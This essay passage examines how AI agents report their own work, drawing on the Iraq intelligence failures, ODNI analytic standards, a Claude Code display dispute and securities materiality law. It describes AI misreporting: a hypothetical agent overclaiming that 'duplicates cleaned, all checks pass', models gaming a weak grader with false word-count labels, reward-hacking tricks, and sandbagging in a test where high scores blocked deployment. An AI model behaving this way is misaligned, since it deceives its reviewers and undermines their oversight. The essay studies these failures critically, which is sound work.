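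A short list of standing questions can miss important information, because nobody can foresee every decision. According to Joint Staff J7, much of the information behind senior commanders' major decisions comes from conversations and broad assessments, not from answers to questions set in advance. An agent's report therefore needs room for unexpected findings as well as answers to the standing questions, whoever writes those questions.

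### How caveats disappeared before the Iraq war

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment, on Iraq's weapons. They judged that Iraq had biological weapons, had resumed making chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Silberman-Robb commission's *Case Study* (2005), part of an inquiry ordered by the President, reports that after the invasion investigators found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical stockpiles, and no sign that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear work after 1991.

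The government also published an unclassified white paper based on the estimate. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two documents. A press account reposted by Global Policy Forum gives some of the changes:

| Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|
| "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production of mustard, sarin, cyclosarin, and VX" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" of the same agents |
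| "we have little specific information on Iraq's CW stockpile" (CW means chemical weapons) | Nothing |

The white paper also left out important dissenting opinions and in one case contained threatening language absent from the classified version, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. The committee concluded that removing the caveats had "misrepresented their judgments to the public".

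Cutting "we assess that" saved three words but presented an opinion as a fact. The overnight agent did the same when it wrote "duplicates cleaned". The log shows that it deleted 312 records because each shared a surname and postcode with another record. The agent judged from this that they were duplicates.

Keeping every caveat would not have been enough. Kerr (2004) points out in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that the classified estimate had plenty of them, yet the committee still found that the agencies had not adequately explained the uncertainties to policymakers. The estimate was 90 pages long, almost twice the average. The Silberman-Robb commission thought that this length encouraged people to read only the key judgments, which had fewer caveats, and also suggested that there was plenty of evidence behind them. A 900,000-word log attached to a five-word message might reassure a reviewer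 in the same way.

The commission was harsher about the short daily reports, including the President's Daily Brief, which it judged to be, if anything, more alarmist and less nuanced than the estimate. In *Case Study*, it partly blames the format, because short articles have little space to express doubt and attention-grabbing headlines have none. Some headlines were more alarming than their articles, much as the title of the Columbia slide was more reassuring than its last line.

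Repetition made this worse, because repeated reports on one topic looked like independent confirmation even when they all came from the same source. Officials who asked questions got answers in the same format, which added to the repetition and could make the topic seem more important to other readers.

Nearly everything the agencies believed about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Some intelligence officials had serious doubts about him before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the United Nations in February 2003, but nobody told Powell. Both the estimate and the speech also included claims from another source that the agencies had officially discredited almost a year before the speech. The commission thought a uniform duty to recall or reissue reports based on fabricated information could have prevented this.

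An agent's report can have the same weakness as the Curveball reporting. Suppose a search script, a subagent and a final check all use the surname-and-postcode rule to confirm that the 312 records were duplicates. The reviewer would see three confirmations, but they amount to one because they all depend on the same rule.

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, though it had no authority to examine how policymakers used those judgments. It blamed the analysts' errors on poor analysis and a lack of good intelligence. It said an estimate that openly relied on Iraq's past behaviour would still have been wrong, but much easier to defend. This suggests that reporting rules could have shown readers how little the agencies knew, though they could not have supplied the missing facts.

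### Directive 203

In 2004, Congress ordered regular reviews of the methods behind intelligence reports, including how well the reports express uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set common standards in 2007 and reapproved them in 2015 and 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

The 2015 text of Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains nine standards of method. Five of them would change the overnight report most:

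- Describe the quality and credibility of the sources.
- Express the uncertainty in each major judgment and explain where it comes from.
- Separate evidence from assumptions and judgments. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment is a conclusion drawn from evidence, analysis and assumptions. If an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong.
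- Consider other explanations, especially where an unlikely event would have serious effects.
- Explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones. A daily report should mention any change but need not confirm that nothing has changed.

For likelihoods, analysts must use one of two sets of terms:

| Term | Equivalent | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
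| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

These terms work well for a single event, such as whether a country will test a missile, but they can make the risk of error in a batch seem too small. If each of the 312 deleted records is "very likely" a duplicate, with a 5% to 20% chance that it isn't, the expected number of wrong deletions is about 16 to 62. An agent should give that number along with the term.

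Likelihood is different from confidence, which depends on how good the grounds for a judgment are. A coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and someone who has tossed it a thousand times can have high confidence in that figure. To keep readers from confusing the two, ODNI forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. The directive doesn't define the confidence levels, and agencies have used them inconsistently.

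Analysts also must not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. Without this rule, an agent could meet most of these standards by hedging every sentence, which would leave the reviewer no better informed.

### Directive 206

ODNI's companion rules, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, require a numbered endnote wherever a judgment depends on a source. The note should cite the most original source that has the information. In an agent's report, the source for the number of deleted records would be the database's response, not a subagent's summary of it.

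ODNI also strongly encourages a short statement about the sources as a whole, covering their strengths and weaknesses, which of them matter most, and which corroborate or contradict one another. Such a statement would have been a natural place to say that the claims about mobile plants rested on one man whom no American intelligence officer had met.

Directive 206 limits how much sourcing a report contains. Analysts should avoid exhaustive lists, and they may not add background references merely to show how widely they looked. This would rule out a kind of evidence that many agents like to include, such as the count of 221 compiled modules in the payments review, which did nothing to support that agent's conclusion.

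Two of the practical provisions would also suit agents. When analysts cite something short-lived, such as a phone call or a web page that may change, their agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. In a crisis, they can send out a report without citing its sources, but must reissue it with the citations within 30 days. An agent could warn about a missing backup immediately and cite the relevant step numbers later.

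Intelligence agencies have begun to adapt these rules to AI. A supplementary standard, signed in December 2024 and released in March 2025 (ODNI, 2025), standardises how analysts cite open and commercial data. Federal News Network reports that this includes AI-powered services. However, the standard is written for people who use such services as sources, which is a different task from an agent reporting on its own work.

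### The overnight message, rewritten

Under these rules, the agent's five words might become:

| Field | Entry | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom line | Deleted 312 customer records as duplicates and found no backup. Hold today's invoices until someone has checked the deletions. | Conclusion first |
| Run | Clean-up of the customer database, steps 1 to 1,200. Written by the agent that did the work. | Situation report |
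| Standing questions | Customer records deleted: 312. Backup before deletion: none found. Messages to customers: 0. | Critical information requirements |
| Evidence | The database reported 312 deletions (step 641). The agent compared 40 of those records with the ones it kept. The final checks tested only the format of the remaining records. | Directives 203 and 206 |
| Assumption | Records with the same surname and postcode belong to one customer. If not, real customers are missing. | Directive 203 |
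| Judgment | Each deleted record is very likely a duplicate, so expect 16 to 62 mistakes. Confidence in this is low, because the agent did not compare the other 272. | Directive 203 |
| Alternative | Some pairs may be relatives at one address. Comparing email addresses would help to settle this. | Directive 203 |
| Change | 312 deletions, compared with about 20 on a usual night. Reason unknown. | Directive 203 |
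| Sources | The count comes from the database. Only the agent's own matching rule supports the claim that the records were duplicates. | Directive 206 |

The entries come to about 170 words, which the reviewer can read in 43 seconds.

The standing questions are the most dependable way to get the deletion reported. The reviewer asked for the number in advance, so the report includes it whether or not the agent thinks it matters, and a program can read it from the database. The comparison with a usual night also helps. Putting the conclusion first helps only if something else has already ensured that the report includes the deletion.

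A reader can know about the deletion without knowing that it was a mistake. The agent's judgment in the table is badly wrong, since all 312 records belonged to real customers. But the form also includes the assumption behind that judgment, so a reader who knows the customers can reject it. This only works if the agent realised it was making an assumption.

It is uncertain whether reviewers would catch more errors with such a form. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a checklist of requirements and assumptions that was quite similar to parts of the form, and people detected no more wrong answers with the checklist than without it. The intelligence agencies' experience doesn't prove that the form would help either. One of the main drafters of the Iraq estimate told the commission that he would still give it an "A", long after the assessment had begun to look wrong. The commission took him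 to mean that the estimate had met the agencies' own standards at the time.

### What a briefer has that an agent lacks

A president can ask a briefer, "How do you know they were duplicates?" and notice if the briefer hesitates. A reviewer can question an agent too, but the agent may have lost the early part of the run when the harness summarized it, and it may answer fluently even if it doesn't remember. It should therefore answer from the log and cite step numbers.

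Briefers also have careers to protect. ODNI requires every agency to evaluate its reports against the standards and to train its analysts in them each year, so someone who keeps hiding weak sources has a fair chance of being found out. An agent has no reputation to lose, and the nearest equivalent is training, which shapes all of a model's future reports but can't hold it accountable for one it has already written. Career concerns can also distort reports, as they did when officials softened their status colours. ODNI has an ombuds, an independent official who hears analysts' complaints of bias or political interference in confidence. A company could copy the evaluations fairly easily by checking a sample of each month's reports against their logs.

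The third difference is that a good briefer knows the reader, including what they heard yesterday and which words they tend to misread. An agent has only the information in its instructions and stored notes. This gap is probably the easiest to narrow, because the company can give the agent the reviewer's standing questions and the previous night's report.

The comparison with intelligence analysts is also loose because they mostly write about other people's actions, while the agent writes about its own and may have reason to make them look good. A unit commander's situation report is closer in this respect. But the agent's claims are far easier to check. A program can confirm the 312 deletions from the database's response in a second, while the analysts had to work out what Iraq's government was hiding.

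## Who decides what the report puts first

The rewritten overnight message gives the number of deletions because the reviewer asked for it in advance. Most reviewers don't ask for anything, so someone else chooses what they will read. The developer of the agent software may choose through its default settings, or the organisation that deploys the agent may choose through its rules. Otherwise, the agent chooses when it writes its final message.

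### The user, by stated policy

Users have the best claim to decide what the report puts first, because they have to act on it and know which facts would be new to them. A one-line instruction is often enough, such as "list every deletion, with the rule for choosing the records". A user's instruction can override many of the defaults in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written rules for its models' behaviour, and OpenAI accepts that no default will suit everyone.

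Users can't foresee everything. Unlike commanders, they have no staff to keep their questions up to date, and they probably write one instruction and forget about it.

A stated policy can also stop working without the user changing it. Claude Code supports mods, which are add-ons that Claude can write for itself. According to Anthropic's (2026) changelog, since 9 November 2026 tool calls made by mods no longer raise a permission prompt, even if the user has set a rule that Claude Code must ask first. Rules that forbid a call still apply, and so does the organisation's policy. A user who wrote an "ask me first" rule in October could easily take the lack of prompts in November to mean that Claude had made no calls covered by the rule.

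### The developer, by default

Many people never change a setting, so a developer's default determines what most of them see. A developer also knows things that no single user does, because it can watch thousands of people use the tool and test one display against another. But it will tend to design for the majority, and it has its own costs to keep down. Claude Code's users argued about both in February 2026.

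Earlier versions of Claude Code listed each file the agent read, with the number of lines. Version 2.1.20 replaced the list with a single line, such as "Read 3 files", and moved the file names behind a keyboard shortcut (Sawers, 2026, *Claude Code hid file-access data*). A developer called Yoshi complained in a blog post that Anthropic was dumbing the product down, and the argument spread to the forum Hacker News.

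Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, answered there under the name bcherny. When the tool first came out, he wrote, the model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before it went wrong. A year later it often ran for minutes, hours or days, and users told Anthropic that they were drowning in output. He wanted to show the most relevant information first and keep the rest available. Anthropic's staff had used the new display for over a month before the release, and he said most users preferred it.

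He gave no figures for that preference. The forum posts don't show what most users preferred either, since people who liked the change had little reason to post. The objectors' reasons are more informative than their number. One objector was a chief technology officer whose company had files with "payment" in their names in several unrelated parts of its code. If the agent opened the wrong ones, the officer could see this from the names within seconds and stop it before it did any work based on them. Another user had learned from a file name that Claude Code had read an SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers. Somebody replied that relying on spotting one line in a stream of output was never secure. It isn't a reliable way to prevent a theft, but it did let the user find out that the key had been read.

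Several people asked what use the number of files was. Cherny replied that Anthropic didn't want to hide everything, and might hide more as models improved. The count shows that the agent is busy, but it leaves out the only information a reader could act on, and one commenter pointed out that a spinning icon would do the same.

Anthropic responded to the objections by changing what "verbose mode" meant. The old verbose mode had shown a lot, including the model's reasoning and its subagents' output. The new one showed file names and search patterns, and put the rest behind Ctrl+O. This was roughly what most objectors had asked for, but many didn't realise it, because the name still suggested a lot of text and the screen also described Ctrl+O as "verbose output". People who had relied on the old verbose mode lost it, including one whose scripts used it to keep logs. Cherny conceded that Anthropic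 should probably have renamed the mode.

On 17 February, Anthropic also made Claude Code show the current file or search pattern beneath the summary line while the agent was working on it. This helps someone watching the run, but a reviewer who arrives in the morning still finds only the count.

The file names were still in the logs on users' computers. One developer built a free program, claude-devtools, that reads those logs and displays the file activity again, which Sawers describes as rebuilding the visibility layer. Users could override the default because they had the full record and could open it.

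### A reader who cannot glance

The most serious objection was that progressive disclosure overlooked people who use screen readers, software that reads the screen aloud. One such user, the chief technology officer of an accessibility company, explained on the forum that collapsing the text had removed a function rather than reduced noise. The user could not glance at a terminal, so any text that was not spoken was absent. The user could not tell from "Read 3 files" what the agent was doing, but in the old verbose mode the screen reader would have read out transcripts and file contents line by line. The short list of names had been a usable middle ground between the two, and the user asked for a simple setting to bring it back.

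Cherny answered that in the new verbose mode, a screen reader would read aloud only the file paths, as before. If so, that met the user's practical need. He did not say whether anyone on the development team used a screen reader, which the user had also asked.

A sighted reader can open a hidden detail with one keystroke and glance at it, but someone using a screen reader has to listen to whatever opens. The same layout can therefore be convenient for one person and useless to another. A month of testing by Anthropic's own staff evidently hadn't revealed this problem, and a preference survey might not have either, because a problem that affects only a small group barely changes the average.

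### Defaults and the developer's costs

Cherny said slow terminals were one reason for showing less. Commenters replied that terminals had handled far more text for decades, and blamed the way Anthropic had built its display. In a later post about a separate change, Cherny said Claude Code now hid the model's reasoning by default because most people don't look at it, and that skipping reasoning summaries also made the tool faster. But one of the earlier objectors had used the reasoning to catch errors. The model would write that it needed to look at several things, then not look at them. Even if few people read the reasoning, those who do can catch omissions that won't appear in the final message.

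The changelog records other small decisions of this kind. In January, Anthropic changed the word "Interrupted" from red to grey to make it look less alarming, which seems harmless when the user did the interrupting. In March, it made subagents' final reports more concise to save tokens. That is riskier, since main agents rely on those reports, and the changelog doesn't describe what the shorter ones leave out.

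A default that users don't know about is worse than one they dislike, because they can't switch off a default they don't know exists. In June 2026 Anthropic announced interventions that would silently alter some of a model's replies on subjects such as AI chip design, and expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers were outraged, and Anthropic withdrew the policy (Willison, 2026).

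Developers sometimes change a default so that users see more. Claude Code has a view that lists recently blocked tool calls, where the user can approve them after all. Since 30 October 2026, users have been unable to approve a call there unless they can read it in full, which rules out any call too long for the terminal window. The rule covers only this view and can't make anyone read the call, but it matches the amount of detail to the decision being made. A short line may be enough for people who are only following along, but someone about to authorise a command should be able to see all of it. A morning report could work the same way, with an "accept" button that stays inactive until the deletion command from step 641 is shown in full.

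### The organisation, by rule

An organisation can require the same items from every agent and employee before anyone knows how a run will turn out. It also has to answer to customers whose records are lost. An individual user may be happy to skip the line about backups, but the company that must restore the data has good reason to insist on it, and the software increasingly lets it do so. Since 31 October, settings that an organisation manages through Anthropic's servers have applied to Claude Code without an approval prompt.

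Organisations also shape reports to protect themselves. A legal department that fears blame for an omission will ask for every possible warning, because a long report carries less legal risk than an incomplete one. The company can then prove that it disclosed the missing backup, but the reviewer has to find it among forty lines of cautions. An organisation could also do the opposite and keep awkward facts out of writing because the report might end up in court.

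American securities law has dealt with both faults for fifty years. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), National Industries had bought 34% of TSC's voting shares and placed its own people on TSC's board. The two companies then asked shareholders to approve the sale of TSC to National. Northway, a shareholder, sued because the document they sent out omitted facts, including that National's nominees held two of the leading positions on TSC's board.

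The appeals court had held that companies must disclose any fact that a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important. The Supreme Court found this standard too low. Under its test, an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider it important in deciding how to vote. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available, but it need not be enough to change the vote. The Court worried that under the lower standard, managers who feared liability would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It declined to rule that the missing board positions were material as a matter of law, partly because the document already gave National's shareholding and showed that half of TSC's directors were its nominees.

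One test for including a fact in an agent's report might be whether a reasonable reviewer would probably consider it important when deciding to accept, correct or undo the work.

| Fact from the overnight run | Material? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No backup before the deletion | Yes | It affects whether the company can undo the work |
| Matching on surname and postcode only | Yes | A reviewer might reject the rule at once |
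| The checks tested only the format | Yes | "All checks pass" gives a different impression without it |
| A network timeout that the harness fixed | No | It has no bearing on the decision |
| The company wanted duplicates removed | No | The reviewer already knows |

Almost any of the 1,200 steps *might* matter to somebody, so under the appeals court's standard the report would approach the length of the log. The Supreme Court refined its own standard in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about merger talks that might have failed. Whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its size, much like the first two terms of the ranking rule for steps, so a loss of 312 customers can be material even if it is unlikely.

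The test is weak here because somebody still has to apply it. Judges do so after the event, with lawyers on both sides, while an agent or a program has to do it overnight and alone, and models' judgments of what is important agree only weakly with people's. The word "reasonable" also hides differences between readers, as the screen-reader user's complaint shows. But a company can at least check how well the test is working by showing a few reviewers an old report and a fact it omitted, without telling them how the run turned out, and asking whether they would have wanted to know about the fact.

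### The agent, by judgment

Rules written in advance don't cover surprises, and of the four, only the agent was present for the whole run. It can notice that a search for a backup found nothing and that this matters more than usual because the next step is a deletion. People already rely on this judgment more than they once did. Cat Wu of Anthropic told the blogger Simon Willison that users of the first version of Claude Code had to watch everything it tried, and that Wu used to read each permission prompt extremely carefully.

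OpenAI and Anthropic both now have written rules that affect how an agent reports. The OpenAI document requires a model to say explicitly when it can't carry out an instruction. It also treats deliberately withholding information as a form of lying if the information would materially change the user's understanding, a standard close to the Supreme Court's test. In August 2026 the company added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

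Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for Claude, asks the model to be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is, and any mistakes it made. Anthropic wants Claude's standard of honesty to be substantially higher than the standard in many accounts of human ethics, and thezvi quotes this passage with approval in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Claude should share relevant information by default, but other considerations can outweigh this, including the deploying company's legitimate business reasons.

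By these rules, "duplicates cleaned, all checks pass" was a poor report because it left out the missing backup. But the rules are aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. The overclaim rates in tests of agents' file reviews also show that agents often fall short. The rules also allow a business that builds a product on the model to restrict what the agent reports, because OpenAI's order of authority ranks the business's instructions above the user's. If the user asks for every deletion and the business requires messages of no more than 20 words, the agent should normally keep to the business's limit.

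The agent's typical failure is grading its own work. OpenAI has tried to address this by changing what the agent gains from being candid.

### Training a separate confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model had answered, a system message asked it for a second output, the confession, with three parts:

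1. all the explicit and implicit instructions and goals that the answer should have met
2. an analysis of whether it met each one
3. any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.

During training, a separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty, and that score did not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated and admitted it therefore kept any reward it got by cheating and received more for the admission.

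A model might also learn to fool the second grader, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, expect honesty to earn more reward. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a real attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training will favour the trick. When the model then has to confess, denying the trick might also work half the time. But the model can point to exactly how the trick worked, which makes an honest confession easy to verify. If the second grader accepts honest confessions 90% of the time, honesty earns an average reward of 0.9 and denial earns 0.5. Honesty can therefore earn more even when the grader is often fooled, as long as the truth is easier to prove than the lie.

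One experiment tested this with a weak grader. The tasks set a word count for each sentence. In one, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the grader, which counted poorly, increasingly accepted these labels. The same grader scored the confessions, but they still became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

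Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is the chance of both happening, so the share of faults that went unconfessed must be higher. If the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, it would have left 11% of its faults unconfessed, or 44% if it misbehaved in 10% of cases.

Almost all the misses occurred when the model was confused by the instructions or didn't realise it had made a mistake. That is reassuring about deliberate lies, but less so about the overnight run, where the agent hadn't cheated but had mistaken 312 customers for duplicates. The third part of the confession would have been more useful there than the second, because an agent that listed its judgment calls might have mentioned the surname-and-postcode rule.

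Barak and colleagues report from later work that further training generally made the model more likely to name its bad behaviour as a failure, but results seemed to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. In that test, the model had learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent misses, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why. They also warn that a model may answer questions honestly without mentioning anything nobody thought to ask about. In many comparisons, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the model's reasoning, although some of the tests were poorly suited to confessions.

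OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept. A confession about a long run, such as one of 1,200 steps, would have to be selective too, and the agent would choose what to include. Candour could also count against an agent again after training, because a company that chooses between two agents by counting the faults they confess will buy the less honest one.

### Should the agent choose what goes into its own report?

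The case against letting it choose runs as follows:

1. People judge the agent's work largely by its report.
2. Training that rewards approved work therefore favours reports that leave out faults.
3. A reader can't tell from a report alone what is missing.
4. So somebody other than the agent should choose the contents.

The second premise is the least certain because nobody has shown that this kind of training causes agents to overclaim. Confession training also suggests that a developer can weaken the incentive to overclaim without replacing the report's author.

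Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion goes too far, because the agent has information that nobody else has. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says an agent is expected to fill in missing details by itself while controlling side effects. The agent is best placed to know which details it filled in and why, since logs rarely record its reasons. Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model can also draw on the internal activity behind its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down, though they have not yet tested how much this helps. The agent's account of its reasons may also be wrong or incomplete, as in the underperformance test. It is therefore better to have the agent supply what only it can know, without letting it decide which questions to answer.

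Outside selectors make mistakes too. Monitors often fell short on real coding logs, so replacing the agent's choices with theirs could easily make a report worse. Outsiders also have their own interests. The agent's developer may have built the monitor that checks it, and the manager who chose the agent may decide what counts as a problem.

Company accounts are a useful comparison. The law has managers prepare them because they know the business, even though they have an interest in making the accounts look good. Outside auditors then check the accounts against rules that neither side wrote for that particular case. This suggests that whoever is judged by a report can write it, but should not have the final say on what it leaves out.

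### Dividing the decision

Most of the failures above come from letting one party decide everything, so it makes sense to divide the decision. The organisation could set a few mandatory items before the run, such as deletions and backups, and have a program fill them in. The user could add questions. The agent would then report anything else that meets the materiality test, and a second model would read the log and do the same.

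| Who chooses | The 312 deletions | The matching rule | A surprise nobody asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's questions | If asked | If asked | No |
| Mandatory items | Yes | Only if on the list | No |
| Agent alone | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Mandatory items, agent and second model | Yes | Two chances | Two chances |

A second model can restore facts that the agent left out of its report only if it can add to the report as well as cut from it. Suppose the agent would mention 70% of the important facts and the second model would recognise 50%, independently of each other. If the second model can only cut, the report keeps only the facts that the agent mentions and the second model recognises, which is 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%. If each can add and neither can delete, the report loses only the facts that both miss, and 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 85% survive. The real gain would be smaller because two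 models will often overlook the same things.

Reports get longer when items are added and none are removed, and mandatory lists tend to grow after every incident. A fixed word limit would help, perhaps 100 words each for the agent and the second model. Dropping mandatory items that haven't changed anyone's decision in a year would also help, though rare but disastrous events should stay on the list regardless.

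The user should have the most say over the order of the report, which is a separate question from its contents. An organisation can require the report to include the missing backup without dictating where it goes, except that it shouldn't be below the point where people stop reading. A salesperson may want the deleted names at the top, an administrator may want the commands there, and someone listening to the report may want a few short lines with no collapsed text. The developer should provide a sensible default order and keep the log in a form that lets others build a different view.

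Where the agent and the second model disagree, the report should print both entries and label who wrote each, so that the reviewer can settle the disagreement. An example is "Agent: all 312 were duplicates. Second model: 272 were never compared", which takes three seconds to read.
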